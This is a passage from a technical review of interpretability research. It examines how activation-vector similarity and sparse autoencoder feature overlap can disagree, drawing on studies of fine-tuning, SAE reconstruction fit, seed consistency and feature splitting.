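The exponent for contrastive directions was also above 2 in the other five models tested, so models seem to favour these directions over their mixtures, but only slightly. The true preference may be stronger if the contrastive directions match the model's features imperfectly. In a toy model with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from them.

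SAE features do better here than in the earlier post, but the two tests measure different things. The post compared how far the activations had to move along each kind of direction, while the exponent corrects for each direction's sensitivity. A feature can therefore need as large a push as a random direction and still have more effect than its mixtures. The paper also tested only 33 SAE features, the most active in a large sample, in one model.

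The exponent isn't a reliable detector of features yet. Heimersheim reports that searching for directions with a high exponent turns up pathological ones. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the test to directions from J-lens, an Anthropic method supported by other evidence, they did not look like features. Ferreira da Silva took this as a reason to trust both J-lens and the exponent less. The plateaus might also have a cause other than the suppression of interference, such as a general tendency of later layers to pull unusual vectors back towards familiar ones.

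### Edited vectors and edited prompts

When comparing prompts, a small distance therefore does not guarantee a small effect. Qwen's 20° rotation towards Mandarin is a relative distance of only 0.35, about half the distance that GPT-2's activations could be moved in random directions with little change in its output. The models and layers differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But even within their own experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the KL divergence was up to about 70 times larger for the most effective direction than for the least effective.

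A residual distance therefore needs a comparison that takes direction into account. One option is to add realistic random displacements of the same length to the original vector and check whether the prompt's displacement has a larger effect. The y − z baseline is suitable because it reflects how activations vary and does not subtract the original vector.

A large effect would still not show that the meaning had changed, because the direction between the English and Mandarin prompts was among the most effective even though the prompts were translations of each other.

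These experiments also edit vectors at only one layer, whereas a new prompt changes vectors at many positions and layers, and attention can draw on all of them. An edited vector may be one that no text would produce. Aleksandrov and colleagues largely avoided this problem by transferring displacements between real prompts. The same approach could test rewording. Researchers could take the displacement between "The committee voted to approve the budget" and a paraphrase, and the displacement between the same sentence and a version with "reject" in place of "approve". They could then scale both to the same length and compare their effects on the model's answer to "Did the budget pass?"

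## One activation change measured with different dictionaries

A change in activations can look small or large depending on whether a researcher compares the activation vectors or the SAE features computed from them. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared both on the same texts before and after fine-tuning a model. The cosine similarity between the vectors stayed at or above 0.96, while the similarity between their feature activations fell as low as 0.557.

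Chopra trained four copies of the instruction-trained Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) or writing calls to software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each and the last had 50. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2, with widths of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 features at layers 7, 13 and 22. The table gives the similarities at the end of training for the widest SAEs, averaged over token positions.

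| Task | Layer 7, vectors | Layer 7, features | Layer 13, vectors | Layer 13, features | Layer 22, vectors | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

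Chopra kept the prompts fixed and changed the model, while the experiments on rewording and added context did the reverse. The two measures can still disagree in the same way when only the prompt changes.

Chopra concludes that the stable vectors hide a large change in meaning, but the vectors are less stable than a similarity of 0.96 suggests. If their length stayed the same, they moved by 28% of that length, which is as far as meaningless padding moved the vectors of Gemma 2 2B. Neither column has a baseline, such as the similarity between unrelated texts, so it is hard to say which of the two figures is surprising.

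The measures also rank some changes differently. For GSM8K and tool calls, the vectors changed more at layer 13 than at layer 7, but the features changed less. Each layer has its own SAE, so differences between the dictionaries may explain this.

### How a shared component can hide a change

One possible explanation is that all the vectors have a large component in common. Suppose two vectors share a component of length 10 and also have components of length 1.5 that are perpendicular to it and to each other. Their cosine similarity is

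10² / (10² + 1.5²) = 100 / 102.25 ≈ 0.978

The angle between the vectors is only about 12° because their shared component is so long. Removing that component reduces their similarity to 0.

An SAE can remove a shared component from an activation vector. In Chopra's formula, the encoder subtracts the decoder's constant from the vector before computing the features. If the constant matches the shared component, the features represent only what is left.

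Activation thresholds can widen the gap further. The table assumes that the constant accounts for the shared component of 10 and that each of the other two coordinates has its own feature with a threshold of 1.

| Before | After | Similarity of vectors | Without the shared component | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1.5, 0) | (10, 0, 1.5) | 0.978 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 1.1, 1.1) | (10, 1.1, 0.9) | 0.9998 | 0.995 | 0.707 |

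In the first row, the shared component accounts for the whole disagreement. In the second, removing it has little effect, and the similarity falls because one feature drops below its threshold. If a permanently active feature, rather than the constant, represented the shared component, the feature similarity in the first row would also be 0.978.

Gemma 3 1B probably has a large shared component. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports an anisotropy of 0.982 for the instruction-trained version. Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions. Jeong warns against using cosine similarity to compare the geometry of different models when anisotropy exceeds 0.95.

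The effect differs between models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the vectors for each type of token and measured how far the averages were from their common centre. At GPT-2's last layer, the mean distance was about 0.3 times the length of the centre vector. Two averages that far from the centre, in perpendicular directions, would have a similarity of 0.92. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2, the mean distance was 0.6 to 0.7 times the centre vector's length, which would give a similarity of about 0.7.

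Chopra did not test this explanation. A first test would be to subtract the average activation from the vectors and compare them again. If their similarity fell to about that of the features, the shared component would explain most of the gap. Comparing the features' pre-activations would show how much the thresholds add to the gap.

Subtracting the average can improve one measure and worsen another. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's vectors for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Subtracting the average raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group tested. The shared direction can evidently carry some useful information.

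### Does the SAE still fit the changed model?

Chopra argues that any change in the features must reflect a real change in the model, because the SAEs were frozen. A frozen SAE does always give the same features for the same vector, but it learned its directions and thresholds from the original model's activations. If training moves the activations to a region that the SAE reconstructs badly, the features may no longer describe them well, and low similarity may partly reflect this poor fit.

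Chopra does not report the reconstruction error and L0 after training, although measuring them again is the obvious check. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) made this check after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. The original SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained before pruning. After half the weights were removed, it left 2.4% unexplained with a pruning method called Wanda and 7.7% with one that removes the smallest weights.

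The second method also reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. If an active set shrinks by that much, its Jaccard overlap with the original set can be at most about 0.39 (4.5/11.4), even if every remaining feature was active before. A researcher who saw only the overlap might think that new concepts had replaced the old ones, when most of the old features had switched off.

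When only the prompt changes, the SAE is still applied to the model it was trained on, so a poor fit is less of a concern. The fit can still be poor if the prompt is very unlike the SAE's training text. Researchers have also shown that deliberately chosen inputs can distort SAE readings.

### The same change with three dictionary widths

To find which features the training affected, Chopra also moved the original vectors one standard deviation along each main direction of change and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then used the features' Neuronpedia labels to sort them into groups such as "code", "reasoning" and "collateral" (features unrelated to the task).

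The collateral share depended on the dictionary. For tool calls at layer 22, it was 42.5% with the narrowest SAE, 26% with the middle one and 12% with the widest. For GSM8K at layer 7, it rose from 30% to 50% with the wider SAEs. Chopra suggests that wide dictionaries separate concepts more cleanly, which fits the first result but not the second. The feature counts are also small, with only ten behind each GSM8K percentage.

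The claim that safety training mainly affects early layers rests on a count of 30 affected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method kept the ten features that flipped most often for each direction it flagged as unusual, so the counts only show that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities suggest that the later layer changed more. After WildJailbreak training, the features had a similarity of 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22.

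### Dictionaries from different random starts

Two SAEs with the same width and training data can learn different features because their weights start from different random values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two such SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in a 131,000-feature SAE for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a smaller SAE for Pythia-160M.

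Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much better agreement is possible. They measure it with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of m features with directions aᵢ and a′ⱼ, it is

PW-MCC = (1/m) max Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′_π(i))|

where π pairs each feature in the first dictionary with a different one in the second, and the maximum is over all such pairings. Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other has (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best pairing has similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.9.

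Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the residual streams of two models. They tried several sparsity settings for each type and reported the one with the highest score.

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK (k applies on average over a batch) | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated (a separate gate decides which features are active) | 0.737 | 0.703 |
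| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| P-Anneal (the sparsity penalty changes during training) | 0.611 | 0.573 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.474 | 0.572 |

These scores are average similarities, while the 30% is the share of features above a cutoff, so they don't directly contradict each other. The models, widths and settings also differed. Common features agreed best. In the TopK SAE for Pythia, the average similarity rose from 0.514 for the rarest features to 0.964 for the most common.

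Song and colleagues recommend measuring consistency routinely and using it to choose the SAE's type and sparsity. They also prove that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from order and scale, under ideal conditions that include perfect reconstruction and sufficiently varied data. SAEs for real language models don't reconstruct perfectly, so the proof gives a reason to expect better consistency but doesn't guarantee it.

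Researchers have not settled which type of SAE is most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed better than TopK ones, and so did Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if at least 95% of other training runs found a similar one. In GPT-2, 81% of features were stable in a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with k = 64. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%).

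Rarely used features may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many such features, which lowered the average, while Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that pushes inactive features to become useful.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Pooling features from several runs and building a new SAE from the most reproducible ones worked better and lost almost no reconstruction quality.

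An overlap score can be reliable even when the dictionary is unstable. The score compares two prompts within one SAE, so two SAEs could contain different features and still give the same overlap. Unstable features are also active less often. A rough calculation from Gerasimov and colleagues' figures suggests that they made up about 10% of the TopK dictionary but only about 3 of the 64 features active on a token. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or next-token prediction.

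Unstable features may still matter more for rewording than one would expect from those numbers. Their descriptions mentioned parts of words 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features, so a change of wording could easily turn them on or off. None of these three studies tested how much the overlap between two prompts varies from one SAE to another. Researchers could test this by encoding the same prompts with several SAEs that differ only in their random initialization.

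### When one feature becomes several

A wider dictionary can divide one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a punctuation feature that becomes separate features for question marks, full stops and commas. Unlike in absorption, no general feature remains.

The prompts "What is the capital of France?" and "Tell me the capital of France." make the same request but end in different punctuation. The table shows invented features at the last token for two dictionaries.

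| Dictionary | Active on both prompts | Only on the first | Only on the second | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | France, capital city, request, punctuation | None | None | 4/4 = 1 |
| Wide | France, capital city, request | Question mark | Full stop | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Both rows use the same model, prompts and vectors. The narrow dictionary leaves the difference between the two marks in the reconstruction error, whereas the wide one represents it with features. The lower overlap therefore reflects a real difference in form, even though the request is the same. Splitting can also raise the overlap. If the wide dictionary also split "France" into two features, each active on both prompts, the overlap would be 4/6, or 0.67.

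A toy model in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) shows why an SAE might split features even when doing so captures no new concepts. Two features, A and B, are enough to represent A alone, B alone and both together. But an SAE can use three features, one for each case, so that only one is active at a time. SAE training rewards this because it lowers L0.

If A stands for "shovel" and B for "yellow", the two-feature dictionary gives "shovel" and "yellow shovel" an overlap of 1/2. The three-feature dictionary gives 0, even though both phrases describe a shovel.

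It is often unclear whether a split reflects the model or the SAE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that narrower features may correspond to real structure in the model or only help the dictionary meet its training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchical concepts. Its example is a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that splits into features for digits, letters and other characters. A model could have a general concept of base64 even if a wide SAE has no single feature for it.

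SAE width can therefore change an overlap score even when the model and prompts stay the same, as it did with Karne's wider SAEs. A matched baseline has to come from the same SAE as the overlap score it is compared with.
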